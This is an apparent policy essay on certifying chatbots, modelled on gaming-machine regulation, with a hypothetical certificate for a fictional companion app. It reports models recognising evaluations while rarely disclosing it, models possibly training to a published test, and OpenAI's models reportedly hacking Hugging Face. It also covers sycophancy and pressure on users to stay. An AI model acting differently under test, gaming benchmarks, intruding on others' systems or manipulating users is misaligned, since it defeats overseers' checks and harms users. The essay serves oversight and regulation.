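A laboratory that opens a new account for every test is testing the chatbot without any user history. Jain and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average, and then asked several models for personal advice with and without this history. A memory profile summarising the user increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not necessarily make a chatbot sycophantic.

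A laboratory needs more than two conditions to separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of a long conversation, because Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the earlier conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a suitable design, giving the model a profile that either matches the user or does not, and varying whether the earlier conversation reveals anything personal. The laboratory could also vary signs of distress, asking the same question once calmly and once after the user has mentioned a sleepless week.

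### Models that recognise a test

A slot machine cannot detect that it is in a laboratory unless someone programs it to, as Eddie Tipton programmed his lottery generators to behave normally on most days. A language model may infer from the conversation that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests described in Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6. The Institute's report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight, including audits before release, could deteriorate as models improve.

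Claude may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and these figures do not show that it hid any retention tactics. They do make a test that finds no such tactics weaker evidence, because a chatbot that recognises the test may treat customers differently. Test conversations should therefore look like ordinary ones and run through ordinary customer accounts. Using those accounts would also include the company's hidden instructions to the model, which Kran and colleagues could not test. The laboratory could also check the results against records of real conversations.

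Companies may also train their models on a published test. Gaming standards can be public because knowing the formula for the return to player does not help a manufacturer fake it. A chatbot, however, could learn to handle the 969 published opening messages well and still handle others badly. Huang and colleagues therefore kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released after the opening messages became public, also had the lowest failure rates on the secret set, so their improvement was probably real.

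### Evidence from inside the company

A company's records may contain some of what a laboratory struggles to infer from a chatbot's replies. An inspector could learn what Chai was optimising by reading how its reward model defined an engaging reply, without running any test conversations.

Because companies can also tune for retention through A/B tests, an inspector would need the records of release decisions as well as the training objective. Where a company uses a reward model, the inspector could test it by giving it pairs of replies to the same goodbye, one that lets the user go and one that pleads with them to stay. If the pleading reply usually scored higher, training would push the chatbot towards pleading, even if it had rarely pleaded so far.

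Usage data would help with rare tactics and long periods of use. A tactic too rare for a laboratory to find in 3,000 conversations might appear thousands of times in a company's logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used records from people who had sent up to tens of thousands of messages. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This does not prove that romance prolonged the conversations, since people who wanted a long talk may also have been more romantic. Such records are extremely private, so a regulator might ask the company to run an agreed analysis and let an independent auditor check it.

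Randomised trials with real users are the best way to test whether a tactic changes behaviour. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a small-scale version, in which a chatbot made manipulative suggestions at fixed points in live conversations about planning a trip or preparing a presentation. The participant had to make a choice after each suggestion, so the researchers could see whether the suggestion had worked.

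Testing for dependence would take many more people and much more time. Suppose 1% of users become dependent on a chatbot without a certain feature and 1.2% do with it. A trial would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that large is far beyond most universities, but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users that already runs A/B tests. The company could not ethically give people a feature it believed to be harmful, but it could remove an existing one from a random group and follow everyone for six months, about as long as a Nevada field test.

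The trial would also need a sensible comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

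## Which parts of gaming certification could carry over to chatbots?

A laboratory can measure how often a chatbot generates pleas for users to stay, but gaming certification also depends on licences, file checks, logs, field tests and a regulator that can withdraw approval. Most of these could work for chatbots if regulators adapted them, and a few could carry over almost unchanged.

Legislators would have to write new law, because gambling law applies to bets and prizes, and a chatbot offers neither. The Regulatory Review's *Detoxifying Addictive Tech* summarises an argument by the legal scholar John Chung that gambling law does not even cover the "loot boxes" sold in video games, since their contents have no real monetary value.

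| Gaming mechanism | Does it carry over? | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of firms | In altered form | Registration instead of a licence |
| Approval before release | In altered form | Compulsory only for companion apps and children's products |
| Access to source code | In altered form | Training objectives and release records matter more than code |
| File signatures | Almost whole | Outsiders must check what the servers are running |
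| Control of changes | In altered form | A change of tone counts as a change to the product |
| Limits on adapting to the user | In altered form | Memory is allowed, but extra pressure on vulnerable users is not |
| Logs of personalisation | In altered form | Logs record the effect on the user as well as the reason |
| Field tests | In altered form | Researchers measure wellbeing and dependence |
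| Live monitoring | In altered form | A measured rate replaces the calculated return |
| Incident reports | Whole | Companies must also look for incidents |
| Accredited laboratories | In altered form | The regulator assigns the laboratory |
| Limits on speed or session length | Mostly not | Default limits for children are the exception |

### Firms, approval and access

Nevada investigates a gaming company's owners before it grants a licence, largely to keep criminals out of a cash business. A similar background check would reveal little about whether a chatbot company trains its model to keep people talking, so registration would be enough. A less prominent Nevada Gaming Commission rule would be more useful. It requires each manufacturer to employ or retain someone who understands its devices and can answer the regulator's questions by a set deadline.

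The Commission also makes licensed manufacturers review any code that outside contractors write for them. Many companion apps run on another company's language model. Under an equivalent rule, the app's maker could not disclaim responsibility for that model. It would have to test the model's behaviour instead of reviewing it line by line, because nobody can do that with billions of parameters.

Compulsory approval makes most sense when a product could do harm before anyone notices and the regulator has a clear pass mark. Researchers cannot yet supply a pass mark for dependence, but a regulator could set one for conduct, such as whether a chatbot pressures users to stay when they say goodbye. That would be enough to justify compulsory approval for companion apps and chatbots aimed at children. Companies could release other chatbots once they had filed test results, and the regulator could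 intervene later.

Gaming laboratories receive the complete source code and compile it themselves. An inspector would learn little about a chatbot's manner from its code, and would mainly need the definitions of the rewards used in training, the hidden instructions given to the model and the reasons the company chose one version over another. Adam's Law gives auditors access to all the documentation they reasonably need, but the text reproduced by GovBuddy also allows the company to restrict note-taking and copying and to require auditors to read the material on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

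### Keeping the approved version in use

A hash identifies a language model's file as reliably as it identifies a slot machine's program. The hash would also have to cover any separate program that ranks replies, such as Chai's reward model.

The location of the files is a bigger problem. A Nevada inspector can walk up to a machine and check its hashes, but a chatbot runs on the company's servers, and a dishonest company could hash the certified file while running a different one. Some server processors can sign a statement of the software they have loaded, which would help. A laboratory could also send test messages from ordinary accounts and check that the replies still follow the certified pattern.

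Nevada's rules on changes to gaming machines would need more revision because they exempt most changes to artwork and sound, while a chatbot's manner is much of what the regulator wants to control. A similar exemption for chatbots could have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Adapting to the user

Ontario's ban on using a player's history would rule out memory if regulators applied it to chatbots, and personalisation is part of what makes a chatbot useful. Without memory, someone with a long illness would have to explain it again in each new conversation.

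Nevada's approach is a better model. A Nevada machine may use facts about a player to choose which games to offer, but the odds within each game do not depend on who is playing. Similarly, a chatbot could use its memory to choose subjects, vocabulary and the level of an explanation, but it would not be allowed to be sycophantic or press users to stay more often when they seemed lonely or distressed. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot meets this limit with matched pairs of conversations. The limit looks achievable, since GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when Jain and colleagues gave it a user's history.

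Some cases would remain difficult. For example, when a chatbot remembers a user's bad week and asks about it, the question is considerate but also gives the user a reason to return.

Logs would help investigators with such cases. For each reply, the company could record which memories the model received and whether the system used any score predicting that the user was about to leave. The log would not need to contain the conversation. Unlike Nevada's logs, it should also show what the system did differently as a result. The company should keep it for longer than 30 days because dependence may take months to develop. Keeping records for longer increases the risk to users' privacy, so the company should separate them from users' names.

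### After release

Nevada's six-month field tests check that a gaming machine works properly. For chatbots, it would be better to use a trial of that length to test whether a feature makes people dependent. Continuous monitoring could then detect changes too small to find in a laboratory, although chatbots have no equivalent of a gaming machine's calculated return to compare the results with.

Incident reporting would need the least adaptation. Adam's Law already requires companies to let outsiders report child-safety incidents to them, and California's Attorney General must set up a public complaints system by 2028. As in Nevada, the weak point is that a company can report only what it knows, and AI companies can be slow to learn of problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a site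 that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A company that can miss its models breaking into another firm's systems could easily miss a chatbot gradually becoming clingier, so a reporting duty should come with a duty to monitor.

Limits on speed and session length carry over poorly. Slowing a slot machine reduces a steady player's expected loss per hour, but slowing a chatbot may just waste the user's time. Chai's results suggest that session length is the wrong target. Ambrose opposes regulating time limits, but the default limits for children in Adam's Law leave the final decision to parents. For adults, a cap on unprompted messages would be better targeted than a cap on minutes.

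### A hypothetical certificate

Suppose a company applies for a certificate for Wren, a fictional companion app for adults that has 300,000 monthly users. The company has further trained an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The thresholds here are illustrative because no regulator has set any.

The company would submit:

- the model, its hidden instructions and any program that ranks replies, with a hash of each
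- the definition of every reward used in training, and the measures used to choose between versions
- the rules for what Wren remembers and when it sends a message first
- the results of all its own tests, including failed ones.

The laboratory would then run the tests in the table. Each maximum is low enough that an app whose true rate was exactly at the limit would pass less than 5% of the time.

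| Behaviour | Limit on the true rate | Test size | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on a user who says goodbye | 1% | 3,000 goodbyes | 20 |
| The same, with lonely or distressed users | 1% | 3,000 goodbyes | 20 |
| Endorsing conduct that independent judges condemned | 10% | 2,000 cases | 177 |
| Discouraging contact with other people | 0.5% | 3,000 conversations | 8 |
| Messages to users who have not asked for them | None | 100 idle accounts for 30 days | 0 |

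If Wren's true rate of pressure at goodbyes were 0.5%, it would pass the first test about 92% of the time, so a sensible company would aim well below the limit. The five companion apps that pressured users in De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test would all fail badly. Even the best of them, at 13.5%, would produce about 400 failures.

After these tests, the regulator would issue a provisional certificate and require a six-month trial. For example, 40,000 volunteers might use Wren, half of them with its long-term memory switched off. If 1% of the group without memory became dependent, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.3% in the group with it. The trial could miss a smaller effect, so the regulator should state on the certificate what size of effect it was able to detect.

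The company would also have to test certain updates before releasing them.

| Change to Wren | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model | All laboratory tests |
| Further training on users' ratings or behaviour | All laboratory tests |
| A new way of ranking replies | All laboratory tests |
| Edited instructions to the model | Goodbye, sycophancy and human-contact tests |
| Longer memory | The same tests, using accounts with a history |
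| A new type of notification | Idle-account test |
| New colours or fonts | An entry in the change log |
| An urgent fix for dangerous replies | Immediate release, with an application within 15 days |

The categories depend on which part of the system has changed, not on how the company describes the change. The 15-day rule comes from Nevada's procedure for emergency modifications.

Between tests, the company would monitor Wren with an agreed grading program and compare each month with the first certified month. If users say goodbye n times in each month and Wren pressures them at a rate p, chance alone should usually keep the difference within:

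tolerance = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100,000 goodbyes a month and a rate of 0.5%, the tolerance is 0.06 percentage points. If the grading program wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 0.2 percentage points, which would still be useful. Repeated goodbyes from the same people would make the monitoring somewhat less precise.

The regulator could withdraw the certificate if the servers were running an unapproved file, if the company had lied in its application or concealed an incident, or if the rate of pressure exceeded 1% in two separate months. Withdrawal would have to work differently than in a casino, where staff can switch a machine off. Fraser and colleagues note that some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI and Replika abruptly made their chatbots less intimate. So the regulator could require Wren to return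 to its last certified version and stop accepting new users, and reserve a complete shutdown for immediate danger.

### Who would do the checking?

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that could keep the riskiest algorithms off the market until someone had shown they were safe. The legal scholar Caleb Griffin has suggested designating addictive platforms as "systemically important", as financial regulators do with large banks, and then requiring them to let users switch off manipulative features.

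Recent American proposals rely on private verifiers. Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, sets out the plan in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set safety standards, licensed organisations would compete to check AI systems against them, and companies would volunteer for checks in return for public trust and greater legal certainty.

California adopted part of this plan in September 2026 with SB 813, which requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how private bodies can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets each applicant propose its own metrics and does not require any AI company to use a verifier. California is therefore arranging to recognise verifiers without first writing a common standard like GLI-11, which laboratories use to test gaming machines. An earlier draft would have required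 the state to develop minimum standards, and BSA, a software trade association, welcomed their removal.

A second law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, it will bar unregistered people from auditing a company's compliance with state AI law. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

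The register may also come too late for the first audits under Adam's Law, which are due by the same day. Because the governor signed AB 1405, the weaker version of the audit section in Adam's Law should apply. A company that commissions its audit in 2028 could therefore use an unregistered auditor, who would be bound by little more than the statute's definition of the audit as "independent".

Illinois has gone further for the most powerful models. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed in July 2026 requires the largest developers of these models to have annual independent audits. Auditors must get all the material they need, according to DLA Piper (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license verifiers for such developers. Fathom reports that Virginia has ordered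 a study of the idea and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. The Illinois law and the federal draft concern advanced models generally, so neither would necessarily lead anyone to test a companion app for retention tactics.

Outside evaluators already have some experience working inside AI companies. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what it received: a version of the report with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both the original and updated reviews and explained the differences. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access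 and more editorial independence than in earlier work.

This is progress, but METR depended on the companies' cooperation, whereas a gaming laboratory gets the source code because the manufacturer cannot sell the game without handing it over. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident also raises a question about independence. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An evaluator that needs a company's money and models is in a weak position if the two disagree, though neither fact shows that METR went easy on OpenAI.

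A certification system could copy Gujarat's reform of pollution audits, with fixed fees, randomly assigned laboratories and repeat tests. Fathom's competitive market would instead let companies shop for a verifier.

### Objections

A certificate could protect a harmful product. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under early drafts of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. That is the right rule, because a clean test of 3,000 conversations is weak evidence of what a chatbot told one user over a year. The rule would not stop customers from trusting a certificate too much, so the regulator should also publish the failure rates and list what nobody has tested.

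Gaming regulators spent decades making machines fair before they did much about machines that were fair but harmful. Chatbot regulators might similarly get good at checking disclosures and crisis messages but never address users' dependence on chatbots. This is a serious risk because regulators tend to test what is easy to measure. They could reduce it by making every certificate expire after two years and renewing it only after reviewing field evidence on harm, though they could still keep renewing certificates on weak evidence.

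General-purpose chatbots are hard to certify because people use them for everything from preparing tax returns to coping with heartbreak. Companies also update them often, but that is a smaller problem because a laboratory could run most of Wren's tests overnight. One answer to the range of uses is to certify a chatbot only for companionship, but someone must then decide which products offer it. As Fraser and colleagues point out, New York's law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" jobs such as research or improving efficiency, while California's exempts those "used only for" such purposes. California's law clearly covers ChatGPT, but New York's may not.

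Free-speech law is probably the biggest obstacle to compulsory approval in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech. The Regulatory Review notes that federal courts have blocked laws on children's use of social media in Arkansas and California. It also summarises the view of legal scholar Matthew Lawrence that courts should find a middle ground that permits some regulation of addictive design.

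In Wren's certificate, the limit on notifications and the duty to keep logs would be easier to defend than the limit on flattery, because they regulate how a company behaves rather than the content of its chatbot's replies. Making the certificate voluntary would avoid much of the difficulty of defending it, but the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to apply. Governments could encourage them to apply by buying only certified chatbots for schools and clinics.

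Small developers could struggle with the cost of certification. Wren's four conversation tests involve 11,000 conversations, which would cost $1,100 at an assumed 10 cents each. If the grading program wrongly flagged 5% of them, having two people each spend five minutes checking every flagged conversation would take about 92 hours of work, or $4,600 at $50 an hour. Few companies with 300,000 users would find that ruinous, though frequent retesting would add up. The six-month trial would cost far more, and a levy on larger companies could pay for it. Regulators could also accept each other's results, much as Nevada may consider approvals from elsewhere when it admits a device to its early-testing scheme. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, since specialist companion apps are often small.

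Certification could not cover every copy of an openly released model, because anyone can download one, alter it and run it at home. It could still cover services such as Wren that offer an open model to the public, and those are the ones with a commercial reason to keep people talking. Australia's online safety code also requires sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, to handle complaints, report to the regulator and make their customers comply with Australian law. Someone who runs a companion chatbot privately would remain outside the system, which is probably acceptable for adults.

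The industry might also come to control its own regulator. Nevada's procedures show how this can happen without corruption. Any interested person can comment on a proposed technical standard, but only casinos and manufacturers with the relevant licences, not players, can formally object to the Commission, which must consider their objections. In California, the working groups that advise on AI verification must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, but no users. The industry does not always agree, however. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both California laws while BSA opposed them.

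Regulators need the companies' expertise. In Australia's system, industry drafts a code and the regulator approves and enforces it. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most balanced of the systems they compared, though they accept that close contact raises the risk of capture. Two simple protections would be giving user groups the same right to object as companies and publishing every test result, so that outsiders could see if the pass mark kept falling.

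### Liability, taxes and bans

Product liability is a simpler alternative to certification. It requires no pass mark and covers harms that nobody foresaw. The lawyer Matthew Bergman argues that it would make social media companies bear the costs of unsafe designs and so lead them to choose better ones. Liability works best for severe harms with identifiable victims. Someone who loses an hour a day to a chatbot that discourages them from leaving has little reason to sue and would find it hard to prove damage. The two policies also work well together, because a court could use test records and logs from certification to establish what the company knew.

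Mahari and Pataranutaporn have proposed a tax on engagement, which would make keeping people online less profitable and wouldn't require any particular design. But it would tax useful conversations as heavily as harmful ones. At one cent a minute, a company would owe $1.50 a month for someone who used its chatbot for 5 minutes a day and $36 for someone who used it for two hours a day. The company might discourage heavy use, or it might pass the charge on to its loneliest customers. A tax on minutes would also do little about tactics that bring people back. And the government would lose revenue if people gave up the habit, as it does from gambling duties when people stop gambling.

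More competition might also help. The economist Fiona Scott Morton and two co-authors argue that large platforms would become safer if users had more alternatives. This could discourage features that people dislike, but it is less promising for sycophancy, which users in OpenAI's test reportedly preferred.

Bans on specific features are quicker and cheaper than certification. A legislature could now ban chatbots from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye or sending unrequested notifications, and an inspector could check for both within a week. But like Nevada's ban on secondary decisions, such bans leave companies room to substitute other features with similar effects. Fraser and colleagues would fill these gaps with a general duty of care towards users, which is harder to evade but leaves companies unsure what they must do.

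For most adult chatbots, a few clear bans backed by liability would probably achieve more for the money than full certification. The case for certification is stronger for companion apps and children's products, where companies have a strong commercial motive to keep users and the harm may build up slowly. Unlike the other policies, certification would also give regulators periodic measurements of how a chatbot treats its users, taken before anyone has been hurt.
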